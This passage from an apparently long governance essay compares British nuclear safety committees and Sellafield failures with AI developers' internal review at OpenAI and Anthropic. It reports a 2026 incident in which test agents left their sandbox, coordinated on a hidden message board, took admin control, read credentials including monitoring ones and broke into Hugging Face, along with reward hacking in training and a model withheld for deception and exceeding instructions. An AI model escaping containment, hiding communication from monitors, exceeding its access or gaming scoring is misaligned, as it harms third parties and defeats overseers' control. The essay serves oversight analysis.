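Under Licence Condition 23 (LC 23), the safety case for a nuclear operation identifies limits, which the licence calls operating rules, and staff may work within them without asking for a new review each time. A developer could do the same for training. For example, a committee might consider a safety case that allows up to 200 agents and a list of approved tools, prohibits internet access and requires monitoring of every action. Researchers could then change their experiments freely within those limits.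 Adding a 201st agent would need a new referral. This may seem petty, but if researchers could exceed a limit slightly without review, they would soon stop treating it as a limit.

### Changing the rules themselves

ONR controls changes to the few pages that determine what the NSC does. LC 13(3) stops a licensee from rewriting a referral rule it dislikes in the NSC's terms of reference, which ONR describes as "frozen" once it has approved them. Under LC 13(12), the licensee cannot change its arrangements for urgent proposals until the NSC has considered the change and ONR has approved it. The licensee runs the meetings and can freely change the more detailed procedures, as long as they do not contradict these documents.

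AI developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks, so a company that finds a rule inconvenient also decides whether that rule is out of date. According to METR's comparison of three early frameworks, updates were to be expected as developers learned more about the risks. That is reasonable, since a framework written in 2023 could not have anticipated Astra.

In its 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, for instance, OpenAI split up the old "model autonomy" category. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, became a research category, as did the ability to survive and replicate. OpenAI warned in the same document that a model combining long-range autonomy with strong hacking skills might bypass sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI had reasons for the change and attached some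 safeguards to the new categories, but the decision looks more questionable after July 2026. Outside reviewers might have asked OpenAI to keep autonomy as a tracked category until the company could measure it better.

The procedure for changing the Frontier Governance Framework is clearer. Named executives or the SAG may propose an update, and OpenAI's legal department oversees the process. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited "for oversight". OpenAI publishes the changes and its justification within 30 days of the update, so the public may learn of a new rule only after it has taken effect. The SSC's oversight is also weaker than ONR's approval, because the framework does not require the committee to agree.

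#### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made the most disputed revision in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

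The critics were still angry in November, nine months after the February decision. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the decision among their reasons. The statement, which had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

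Anthropic's commitment was supposed to hold even when competition made stopping harmful to the company. Anthropic removed it before anyone could see whether it would work under that pressure. The company's argument about competition may well be right, and a promise that a company does not intend to keep would be worse than none, because others would rely on it. The later delay in pretraining shows that Anthropic can still slow down without the commitment, but outsiders can no longer point to a rule that requires it to.

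A British licensee would have trouble making the same argument because all licensees must follow the same standard conditions. It cannot ask to keep an unsafe reactor running on the grounds that a rival station would otherwise sell more electricity.

A developer can make its rules harder to weaken even without a regulator to freeze them. It could publish each proposed change, along with its outside reviewers' advice, 30 days before the change takes effect instead of up to 30 days afterwards. It could also promise never to apply a weaker rule to a model already under review. This would remove the worst temptation, which is to weaken a threshold because a particular model is about to cross it.

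### What a sound referral schedule contains

A developer could fit a good schedule on a few pages. It would include:

- a definition of "change" that covers tests, tools, permissions, the number of agents, computer systems, safeguards and staff, as well as new models
- the grades, each based on the worst that could plausibly follow from an error, with two or three real examples
- the person outside the project who confirms each grade, and the written reasons for it
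- the limits within which staff may work without a new referral
- the reviewers for each grade, whether they receive the papers for advice or only for information, and who releases each hold point
- a running comparison with the last version that had a full review, and a date for the next full review even if nobody reports a change
- an urgent route for safety proposals only, with a full review soon afterwards
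- the procedure for changing the schedule itself

The list of changes that must be reviewed is the part most likely to go out of date. In 2023, few people would have thought to include changes in the number of agents. The reviewers should therefore be able to add items and see the list at least as often as the company trains a major new model.

A developer can test draft grade definitions with little effort by applying them to past incidents. Someone who was not involved grades each change using only its description as it stood the day before the incident. If the cybersecurity evaluation of July 2026 receives Grade C, the definitions need more work.

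## Advice, veto and what happens when reviewers are overruled

A nuclear safety committee (NSC) advises the licensee's managers, who make the decisions, and it has no veto. ONR inspectors check that the committee's terms of reference do not require it to agree, endorse or approve proposals. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has much more formal power because it can halt the release of a model. But a licensee that rejects its NSC's advice must give the regulator its reasons, and no AI developer has to do that.

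### Why an NSC only advises

The licensee is legally responsible for safety, and ONR does not want the licensee's managers to pass any of that responsibility to a committee. If the NSC had to approve the new cooling pump, the manager who wanted it could say after an accident that the experts had agreed. Managers might also prepare less carefully if they expected the committee to catch their mistakes. Committee members who had approved the pump would also have a stake in its success.

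An NSC may still bluntly advise that a safety case is inadequate and recommend that the licensee reject it. It may also recommend approval, provided that someone else makes the decision.

ONR calls a point "advice" only if ignoring it could significantly harm nuclear safety, immediately or later, or lead the licensee to breach a licence condition. For example, members would be giving advice if they warned the licensee that a seal might fail in service because the pump's tests stopped well below the reactor's working temperature. A request for a clearer diagram would go into the minutes as an ordinary comment, which the licensee could ignore without telling ONR.

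Distinguishing advice from comments saves ONR from reading remarks about diagrams, but it also tempts a licensee to label awkward advice as a comment. Much depends on the chair, who should end the meeting by summarising the advice given and any disagreements between members. An inspector who samples the minutes or sits in on a meeting can then judge whether the licensee has used the right label.

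### How a licensee rejects advice

Three paragraphs of LC 13 give the advice its force. Under LC 13(8), the licensee must send ONR a full and accurate record of each meeting within 14 days, including any advice. ONR can also specify which of the committee's papers it wants to see, under LC 13(9). Under LC 13(10), a licensee that intends to reject any advice, "in whole or in part", must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons.

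The licensee must notify ONR once it intends to reject the advice, so ONR can learn of the dispute before the licensee acts. The duty also covers advice rejected "in part", so a licensee that accepts nine recommendations and rejects the tenth must still report it.

ONR also looks for an internal procedure for handling the committee's advice. The licensee's board or senior managers should receive the advice regularly, decide what to do about each piece and tell the chair. If they reject any of it, they should record why in the minutes of their own meeting and share the reasons with the chair, who informs the other members. The licensee then summarises the year's advice, and its response, in its annual review of the site.

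ONR does not have to act on a notice of rejection, and it may find the licensee's reasons convincing. But it can withhold consent for later steps or order an operation to stop, so managers know that overruling the committee may lead to a dispute with the regulator. The arrangement also saves ONR time, because it learns where informed people disagree without attending every meeting.

A small number of notices would be hard to interpret, because licensees might be following good advice or committees might be softening it beforehand to avoid a dispute. An inspector would have to compare the minutes with the papers to tell which.

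### Letters of concern and hold points

The internal oversight function, the standing team that checks the site as well as the documents, has other ways to object. ONR wants it to have access to the company's most senior leaders and the authority to advise managers to stop an activity. ONR also suggests that licensees let the team issue letters of safety concern, which managers must answer formally. If managers choose not to act, their answer should record why.

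Suppose the team finds that technicians have been skipping a weekly test of the backup pump. It writes to the plant manager, who replies that the test wears out the pump and that a monthly one is enough. The manager may be right. But if the pump later fails, investigators will find a dated warning and the manager's signed refusal, and most managers will think harder before refusing if they know this. An AI developer could introduce such letters with little more than a template and a shared folder.

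At some hold points, the oversight team can stop work as well as advise on it. ONR looks for arrangements that require the team's agreement before significant activities, such as commissioning new plant or returning it to service. If the team does not agree, the activity does not go ahead while the two sides resolve the problem.

This is close to a veto, but the line managers remain responsible for safety. They must first satisfy themselves that the pump is ready, and then they also need the team's agreement. It also helps that a hold point only requires a judgement on whether the licensee has done what it said it would do before that stage. Full-time staff who have inspected the pump can judge that with some confidence. An NSC deals with broader questions, on which its members may reasonably differ, and it learns about the plant mostly from papers.

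### The decision chain at OpenAI

OpenAI's most detailed public account of who makes its safety decisions is Appendix B of the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Axios reports that the company is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023 (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

Before a release that the framework covers, staff compile a report on the model's capabilities and, if the model has reached a threshold, another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews them. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with severe risks. That is a strange instruction to give reviewers whose job is to challenge a decision, because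 managers will consider the disruption anyway, and a reviewer who has already allowed for it may leave out an objection that the managers needed to hear.

The chief executive or a designee receives the recommendation, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any decision the group cannot leave open. A member who keeps objecting to the chief executive's plans therefore depends on the chief executive for reappointment.

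So the SAG, like an NSC, only advises, but the two differ in what happens when leadership rejects the advice. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. That access is a safeguard because staff can compare the recommendation with what the company did. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. But the framework does not require leaders to disclose that the SAG recommended something else, or to tell any outside body why they disagreed, though OpenAI could add an equivalent of LC 13(10) in one sentence.

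The board's role in this process has changed since 2023. Under the first version of the framework, the SAG was to send its recommendations to chief executive Sam Altman and the board, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. Under the 2025 version, the recommendations go to leadership, while the SSC has "visibility into processes" and may review decisions and demand reports. The SSC may not know when there is a recommendation to ask for, so OpenAI should send it every recommendation that leadership rejects, without waiting for a request.

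### The SSC and the attorneys general

For the first year or so of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), it was unclear whether the committee could stop a release on its own. In September 2024, OpenAI gave it authority to delay releases "along with the full board". Under the 2025 framework, the committee reviews decisions and the board may reverse them.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 under agreements that cover the powers of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Under paragraph 11 of the California agreement and paragraph 9 of the Delaware one, the SSC may require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting the release of a model. The committee should also have a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI can't withdraw a power it has promised to two attorneys general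 as easily as one that exists only in its own policy. It must also meet regularly with their offices.

Not For Private Gain, the campaign by critics of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right or the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. OpenAI also has not explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. The campaign has asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's rights will survive a stock market listing, reportedly planned for 2027 or sooner.

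The definition matters because the SSC's explicit power to halt applies to releases, but the most serious incident of 2026 involved a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. On 4 July, the company's agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. Whether to resume was a safety decision. The SSC's general remit covers model development as well as deployment, so it could reasonably claim a say in such decisions, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company told the committee about the crash.

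### A veto for each senior reviewer

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training go further by allowing any one of the senior leaders who review a safety case to stop the run. These leaders include the head of safety and the research leaders.

Letting any one reviewer veto a training run stops more dangerous runs than requiring a majority, but it also stops more safe ones. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each recognises half of all dangerous runs but mistakes one safe run in twenty for a dangerous one. If any one of them can stop a run, together they stop 87.5% of the dangerous runs (1 − 0.5³) and about 14% of the safe ones (1 − 0.95³). If two of the three had to agree, they would stop only half the dangerous runs and fewer than 1% of the safe ones. The single veto is better if an undetected dangerous run would do far more harm than a delay, which is OpenAI's reason for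 requiring safety cases.

Real reviewers are less independent than this. The chief scientist and the head of research both answer for the work under review, so they may overlook the same problem or feel the same pressure to continue. The head of safety probably adds the most protection, but could lose the job for using the veto, and the guidelines as described include no special protection for a reviewer who does so. ONR's rule on organisational change would help here. A developer could require that any proposal to replace the head of safety in, say, the year after a veto go to its board.

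OpenAI also pauses a training run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. This means an expensive run can be stopped without anyone having to make that decision, and it stays paused until someone acts to restart it. The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all related runs when a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the safety case. The SSC is to have access to the safety case too, but the executives hold the veto.

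### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

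Kolter said this under questioning in court, which makes it better evidence than a company blog post. But he did not name the models in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, and nobody has published the committee's reasons or the length of the delays. His description could fit anything from a two-day wait for one more test to a two-month wait for new safeguards.

He describes the committee as requesting a delay, though it could have ordered one, and the company agreed. Most oversight probably works like this, since people with formal power seldom need to mention it. The many informal delays may even have done more good than the two formal ones, because it is easier to request data than to allege that a model is unsafe. But the SSC is not known to have insisted on a delay that management opposed, which would be the most important test of its power.

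### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the company had planned to release it in October. The model had done badly in alignment tests, showing a stronger tendency than its predecessors to deceive and to exceed its instructions while working on a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision.

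OpenAI has not said who decided to delay the model. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to the company, after its researchers had voiced concerns, and mentions no committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Management therefore most likely decided on the evidence of its safety staff, perhaps after a recommendation from the SAG. If the SSC had ordered the company to stop, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, because only weeks earlier critics had asked for examples of the committee using its authority.

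The case reflects well on OpenAI's safety staff, whose test results stopped a product that already had a launch date. It is weaker evidence about what happens to reviewers when managers disagree with them, because there is no sign that managers disagreed here. Caution was also easier than usual that week, because OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models after its agents accessed government websites without permission, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day.

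Jackson credits OpenAI for withholding a model but worries that a private company makes such a choice alone. British nuclear practice supports part of his argument. A licensee decides whether its plant is safe, but for some steps it also needs consent from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. OpenAI needs no outside consent to withhold a model, or to release it later.

### The decision chain at Anthropic

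Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has more direct power than the SAG. Under the October 2024 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and the RSO, who decided together whether to proceed. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, the report and any feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the RSO, or to directors if the report concerned the RSO's conduct.

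The requirement to inform the board beforehand is good because directors can object while the decision is still reversible. But both people who make the decision are executives, and if they agree, no independent person has to consent. This makes the RSO more like a second manager who must co-sign the decision than like an NSC.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, most recently in the disputed February 2026 revision. Top management still made the largest safety decisions the company has announced this year, such as November's delay to pretraining.

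#### The trust's shares

The LTBT is the furthest removed from these decisions. It holds Class T shares, a special class that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it planned for the number of those directors to rise with time and fundraising until the trust chose a majority of the board. The trust's four seats now give it that majority.

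To stop a release it opposed, the trust would first have to persuade the directors it had elected. If they refused, it could replace them, and the new directors could instruct the chief executive or dismiss him. This power is considerable but slow to use, and a release decision may take a few days. The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. This gives it time to object, as LC 13(10) does for ONR, but the trust has no right to refuse the actions and, unlike ONR, cannot order anyone to stop.

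Anthropic also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. Amendments ordinarily require agreement between the trustees and either the board or the shareholders, but the company added these "failsafe" provisions because the arrangement was an experiment. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. The 2023 announcement did not give the percentages, which determine how strong the trust is. A threshold of 95% of votes would make its powers very hard to remove, whereas at 67% a few large investors might manage it.

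The failsafe has a fair defence, since trustees choose their own successors and a trust that went badly wrong would otherwise be almost impossible to correct. But shareholders would be most likely to use the provision after the trust had cost them money, perhaps by supporting a long pause. Investors who had lost a dispute over safety could then change who decides the next one.

#### The securities filing

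In its Form S-1, a securities filing of October 2026, Anthropic treats the trust's power as real, describing itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one holder has more than half the votes for directors. Companies can be liable for misleading investors in such a filing, so this is firmer evidence than Anthropic's announcements about the trust. However, the control is over elections, and a vacancy among the trust's seats can leave it without the majority, as happened in early October.

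In the November amendment to the filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. This gave investors notice of an important safety judgement, which is more than most companies offer. From a notice in the style of LC 13(10), investors would also learn whether any reviewer inside the company had advised a different conclusion or a stronger response, and why management had not followed that advice.

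The table compares the formal powers. The RSO entry follows the 2024 policy, and a dash means the developer has published no such rule.

| Body | What it can do | Who can overrule it | Who hears about a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSC | Advise | The licensee's managers or board | ONR, with reasons |
| Nuclear oversight function | Send letters of concern; withhold agreement at some hold points | Managers, with written reasons in reply to a letter | The licensee's board |
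| SAG | Recommend | OpenAI's chief executive or a designee | Employees who ask for a summary |
| Senior reviewers of a training safety case | Stop a training run | – | The SSC, if it reads the safety case |
| SSC | Require safeguards or halt a release | – | – |
| RSO | Decide jointly with the chief executive | Anthropic's board | The board and the LTBT |
| LTBT | Elect and remove directors | A supermajority of shareholders, by changing its powers | – |

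### Should reviewers have a veto?

Reviewers speak more frankly when they only advise. An adviser can say that the temperature data for a pump look insufficient without being certain that the pump is dangerous, because the remark does not stop the project. A reviewer with a veto has to decide whether the same doubt justifies weeks of delay. Many will save the veto for an emergency and raise fewer doubts in the meantime.

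A veto also gives the company a much stronger reason to choose agreeable reviewers, because its product would depend on three votes. A nuclear licensee gains little by filling its NSC with friends, since the committee can't block anything and ONR would notice. Part-time members with no staff of their own may also not know enough to take over a decision from people who work on the model every day.

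Supporters of a veto can answer that advice works at a nuclear site because ONR reads it, and that without a regulator, rejected advice may reach nobody who can act on it. They can also point out that a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot take back the copies, so finding out a month later that the reviewers were right would not undo the harm.

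A veto also means that managers with a launch date have to convince the reviewer, whereas an adviser would have to convince them. This can even help a chief executive who wants to be careful, because it is easier to tell investors that the committee won't allow a launch than to explain a personal decision to let rivals go first.

The case for a veto is stronger at an AI developer that has no equivalent of ONR, but only at the few points where a mistake would be hard to reverse: the start of a frontier training run, internal deployment and model release. Elsewhere, reviewers should advise freely. Nuclear sites divide the work in roughly this way, with the NSC giving advice and the oversight function helping to release hold points.

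The veto should come with two conditions. Reviewers who refuse to release a hold point should say what evidence would change their minds, so that a refusal does not become an indefinite ban. The full board should be able to overrule them, but only by a recorded vote, with written reasons sent immediately to someone outside the company. For OpenAI, the natural recipients are the attorneys general. This arrangement keeps the board responsible for the decision, as a licensee is.

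### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. They clearly had the legal power to do so, since the nonprofit controlled the company. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

Within days, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because they expected to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the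 board.

Nobody had the formal power to overrule OpenAI's directors when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but they agreed to reinstate him less than a week later. A board cannot make employees stay or investors keep investing. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) ever halts a model that most of the company wants to release, it could face the same threat of losing them.

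The comparison has limits, because the dismissal may not have been a safety decision. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed it and, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion. The firm found that they had dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later described a closer connection with safety, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. If so, the board could not have relied on its reviews, whatever powers it had.

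The directors also chose the most drastic measure available. Staff who would resign over the loss of a popular chief executive might accept a three-week delay to one model, particularly if the committee told them which tests had failed. The directors in 2023 left everyone to guess why they had acted. No official outside the company had agreed in advance that they might need to act. They also had no published record of warnings or rejected recommendations to point to, whereas an NSC's minutes and notices build up such a record before a crisis.

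A month later, OpenAI published the first Preparedness Framework, which let the new board reverse leadership's release decisions. The old board had held wider powers. The useful changes since then have been narrower. The SSC can halt a single release without dismissing anyone, the attorneys general have the committee's authority in writing, and Kolter's two delays set a modest precedent.

Employees' opinions have shifted too. Korbak and colleagues, the three dismissed safety researchers, mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". If a committee halted a dangerous model now, many employees might support it. But reviewers cannot count on that support, because the next model might make the employees' shares valuable.

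### Documents that show a review has force

An outsider should first ask a developer for the text that gives the reviewers their power. At OpenAI, this means the contract behind the SSC's approval right and the board resolution on its authority. At Anthropic, it means the trust agreement and the percentages in the failsafe provisions. The outsider should check which decisions the power covers, who can overrule the reviewers, and who can change their power.

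Developers should also keep a register of advice that records, for each serious recommendation, the date, the decision, who made the decision and, if the recommendation was rejected, the reasons. The decision should be dated before the work went ahead. If leaders wrote their reasons for rejecting a recommendation two weeks after the model's release, they were justifying what they had already done. The register should also include letters of concern and managers' replies.

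Each hold point needs its own record of the conditions, the evidence that the team had met them, and who signed to release the work. Outsiders can now only infer who refused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a single page that names the person, with any sensitive test details removed.

The minutes of the board or the SSC should show that members received the objections in time to act on them. The company could send these minutes to an outside body within 14 days, as licensees do. California's attorney general already meets OpenAI's leaders regularly and could ask them to bring a list of every recommendation they have rejected since the last meeting.

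An auditor could also compare the promotions, pay and departures of everyone who issued a formal objection in the past two years with those of similar colleagues. The numbers would be small, and people leave for many reasons. But employees often make this comparison informally and use it to decide whether to object.

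## How internal review fails and what the warning signs are

Even independent, powerful reviewers can hear of a problem too late to stop it. This happened twice at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, and again at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In all three cases, people inside the company had evidence of the problem weeks or months before managers dealt with it.

### Falsified fuel checks at Sellafield

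British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which ran Sellafield, made fuel pellets from plutonium and uranium oxides in a small demonstration plant. The pellets were about 8 millimetres across and had to fit closely inside metal tubes. A laser gauge measured every pellet automatically. Workers then remeasured about 200 pellets from each batch as an extra assurance for the customer, and typed the results into a spreadsheet. In August 1999, BNFL found that some workers had skipped the second measurement and copied figures from earlier batches.

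The spreadsheets had contained evidence of the falsification all along, because some listed identical diameters for different sets of 200 pellets, which real measurements would never produce. A member of the quality-control team eventually noticed the matching lists. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose nuclear inspectors regulated the site before ONR existed, traced the practice back to 1996 in *An investigation into the falsification of pellet diameter data in the MOX Demonstration Facility* (2000). Workers from more than one shift were involved.

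HSE described a tedious job at a badly designed workstation, with hardly any supervision. Workers may also have thought the second check was pointless, because a machine had already measured every pellet. HSE concluded that the fuel was safe to use.

A committee that asked for the inspection records would have received a complete set, with every diameter within limits. Someone had to watch the measurements being taken or compare the raw figures to catch the falsification. BNFL was badly equipped for this. After a separate inspection of the whole site, HSE reported that the company had no effective system of independent inspection, audit and review. It also lacked the resources to carry out even its existing safety arrangements.

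BNFL made matters worse by assuring its Japanese customer, Kansai Electric, that fuel already shipped to Japan was unaffected. It had to retract that assurance in December 1999 because some of the data for that fuel was suspect too. BNFL dismissed several workers, its chief executive resigned, and the company later shipped the fuel back to Britain. HSE made 28 recommendations about how BNFL controlled and supervised work at Sellafield.

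### The leak at the THORP reprocessing plant

Sellafield's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) dissolved used reactor fuel in nitric acid to recover the uranium and plutonium. In April 2005, staff lowered a camera into one of its sealed concrete cells and saw a broken pipe. About 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing some 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium, had leaked onto the floor. The cell's steel lining held all of it, and nobody was hurt.

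HSE published its report on the leak in 2007. The leak lasted about eight months. The pipe had probably begun to leak by August 2004, and it broke completely around the middle of January 2005. It fed a tank that hung from supports so that operators could weigh it. Stirring the contents moved the tank, and the repeated movement cracked the pipe. The original design included restraints against sideways movement, but engineers later removed them.

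Any liquid that escaped would collect in a sump at the bottom of the cell, where a gauge measured the level. Operators were also supposed to take regular samples. But the gauge was unreliable, staff had grown used to its alarms, and they missed many of the samples. Some samples contained uranium, which should not have been there, but nobody investigated properly. The nuclear materials accountants, who compare what enters the plant with what comes out, finally forced a response when their figures showed that a large amount of material was missing.

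BNFL's own inquiry blamed a "new plant culture", in which staff thought a serious leak was hardly possible in such a modern building. Inspectors still look for this attitude. ONR's *Organisational culture guide for inspectors* (current version June 2026) lists, as one sign of complacency, the belief that a plant built to modern standards leaves nothing to improve.

Reading the documents could not have corrected that belief. An assessor could reasonably have accepted the written argument that the gauge and the samples would reveal a leak quickly, but it was no longer true once operators stopped taking the samples.

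The operating company, by then called British Nuclear Group Sellafield, pleaded guilty to breaching three licence conditions, which covered following written operating instructions, keeping safety equipment in working order, and containing and detecting leaks. In October 2006 a court fined the company £500,000, plus costs. THORP did not restart until 2007. HSE had criticised independent inspection at the same site in 2000, five years before the leak, so the recommendations made then had either not been applied in this part of the plant or not been kept up.

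### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that protect its products, to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately, with no access to the internet.

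OpenAI set out the sequence of events in a technical report in August. The table leaves out how the agents did it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal service, which grew into a message board | – |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet. An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
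| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in the ExploitGym test and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the service. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline and closed the weaknesses it had found |
| 7 July | – | Resumed the tests |
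| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | – |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | Stopped the test, connected it with the attack on 20 July and went public the next day |

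The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

#### Who saw the signals

At least three groups at OpenAI saw part of the problem before the attack: a research team in May, the on-call responders in June, and the people who dealt with the outage in July. The responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of the response to the outage still didn't know about it eight days later, so they could hardly ask whether the agents would build another one.

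The June decision looks worse now than it did at the time. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so an alert about hacking would seem normal, much as an alarm from a faulty gauge seemed normal at THORP. The on-call staff also had to judge the activity quickly. It would have helped to decide beforehand which behaviour was outside the test, such as contact between agents that were supposed to work alone, and to require staff to stop the run whenever they saw it.

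OpenAI missed some warning signs in its own data. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from those 198. Looking back, the company also found that cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. In some cases the scoring system had rewarded the cheating.

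OpenAI already had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring, but even a much weaker monitor would have been better than none.

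#### Why nobody stopped the tests

A New York Times report of 29 September describes how internal challenge failed at OpenAI. Marcus (2026) reproduces its opening in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. According to the report, two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, warning that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so that models could be released on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures.

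The newspaper saw the messages, although the employees spoke anonymously and readers have only a summary of the emails. The warning was specifically about monitoring during tests, which OpenAI later named as a gap. The employees did what a good challenger should do, but they took their concern to the people responsible for the schedule. At a nuclear site, they could have asked the oversight team to send a letter of concern.

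Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) heard about any of this before 21 July. The campaign Not For Private Gain looked for evidence and found none either way. It has asked OpenAI to explain in its first annual report how it kept the committee informed and what the committee did in response. The committee did hear afterwards. In its first public statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the SSC on its new controls and their effects, and a week later it promised to go through its findings with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

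#### What OpenAI has changed and published

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, nine days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Since then it has written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the burden of proof on 27 June would have been reversed if the company had graded the alert as severe.

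Besides the statement and technical report, OpenAI keeps a page of updates, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Its September guidelines on training include a section on investigating such incidents, and its November account of risk management includes one on incident response and disclosure. By then OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

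Readers of the published reports can learn what some agents were thinking as they broke into Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI's on-call staff had let them carry on two weeks earlier. OpenAI limited its technical report to technical lessons and said that it was still reviewing its processes. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. This left out the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June and most of the response to the outage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report contains no reasoning by its employees.

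Official investigators may fill the gap. By early November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, urge them to examine how managers designed and supervised the tests, because talk of "rogue" agents helps the company avoid that question. Their warning fits the Sellafield cases, where HSE looked beyond the workers who copied the numbers and the operators who missed the samples. Most of what it learned was about the people who should have been supervising them.

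### What the three cases have in common

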